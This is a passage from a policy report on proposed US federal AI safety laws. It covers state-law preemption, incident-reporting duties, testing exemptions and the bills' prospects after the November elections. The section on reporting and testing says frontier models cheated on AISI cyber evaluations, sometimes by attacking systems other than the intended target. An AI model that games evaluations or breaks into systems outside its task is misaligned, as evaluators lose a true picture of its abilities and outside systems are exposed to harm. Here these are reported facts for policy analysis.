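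Critics mostly object to what states would give up in return. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance. ARI, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, also objects to the override in the revised bill, and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. Singer and colleagues expect California's experiment to provide evidence for federal policy, but the bill would end much of it before it produced many results.

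A smaller problem, apparently an oversight, is that the override of state laws has no delayed start date, while Commerce would have 180 days to set up its reporting system. Developers might therefore have no working duty to report to anyone for up to six months. Keeping the state laws in force until the federal system opened would solve this.

According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft goes further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. This could limit what California's attorney general can win in a lawsuit like the one against OpenAI. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, leaves generally applicable state laws alone. The restriction in Anthropic's draft is also somewhat inconsistent with the company's position in June that state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposals.

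### Whether reporting duties discourage testing

A broad duty to report could penalise the developers who test most, because they could have many incidents to report. AISI found that all five frontier models it examined tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, in 8% to 14% of runs, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Attacking a system other than the intended target was among the most common methods. At those rates, 1,000 runs would produce 80 to 140 attempts to cheat, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

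The Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by exempting tests, but that also exempts the breaches its sponsors cite. It might encourage a company to describe risky work as a test. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, by contrast, a developer might report almost everything to be safe, because it can rarely rule out that a model's behaviour in a test indicates how it would behave in real use. The Act bars the use of reports against the company, which reduces the legal risk of reporting but not the paperwork.

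Exempting planned testing only until a model reaches a system outside the test would avoid both faults. This would place little burden on careful testers, since break-ins were very rare in the runs Anthropic searched.

### Prospects after the November elections

None of the bills has become law, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A sponsor could reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers, but committee work would have to start over.

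Lieu has become more influential since the elections. House Democrats chose him to chair their caucus, and he wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the session ends, which leaves very little time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reports that he is also preparing a broader safety bill and thinks federal AI rules should work like HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law. HIPAA generally sets a national minimum and lets states be stricter. If Lieu has that feature in mind, his bill would take the opposite approach to state laws from the FRONTIER Act.

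The Senate has been working on a separate bill, proposed by Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans. In September, Semafor considered it the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it addressed catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, so it might not have covered hacking tests. By late October, disagreements with Anthropic had put the deal on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026).
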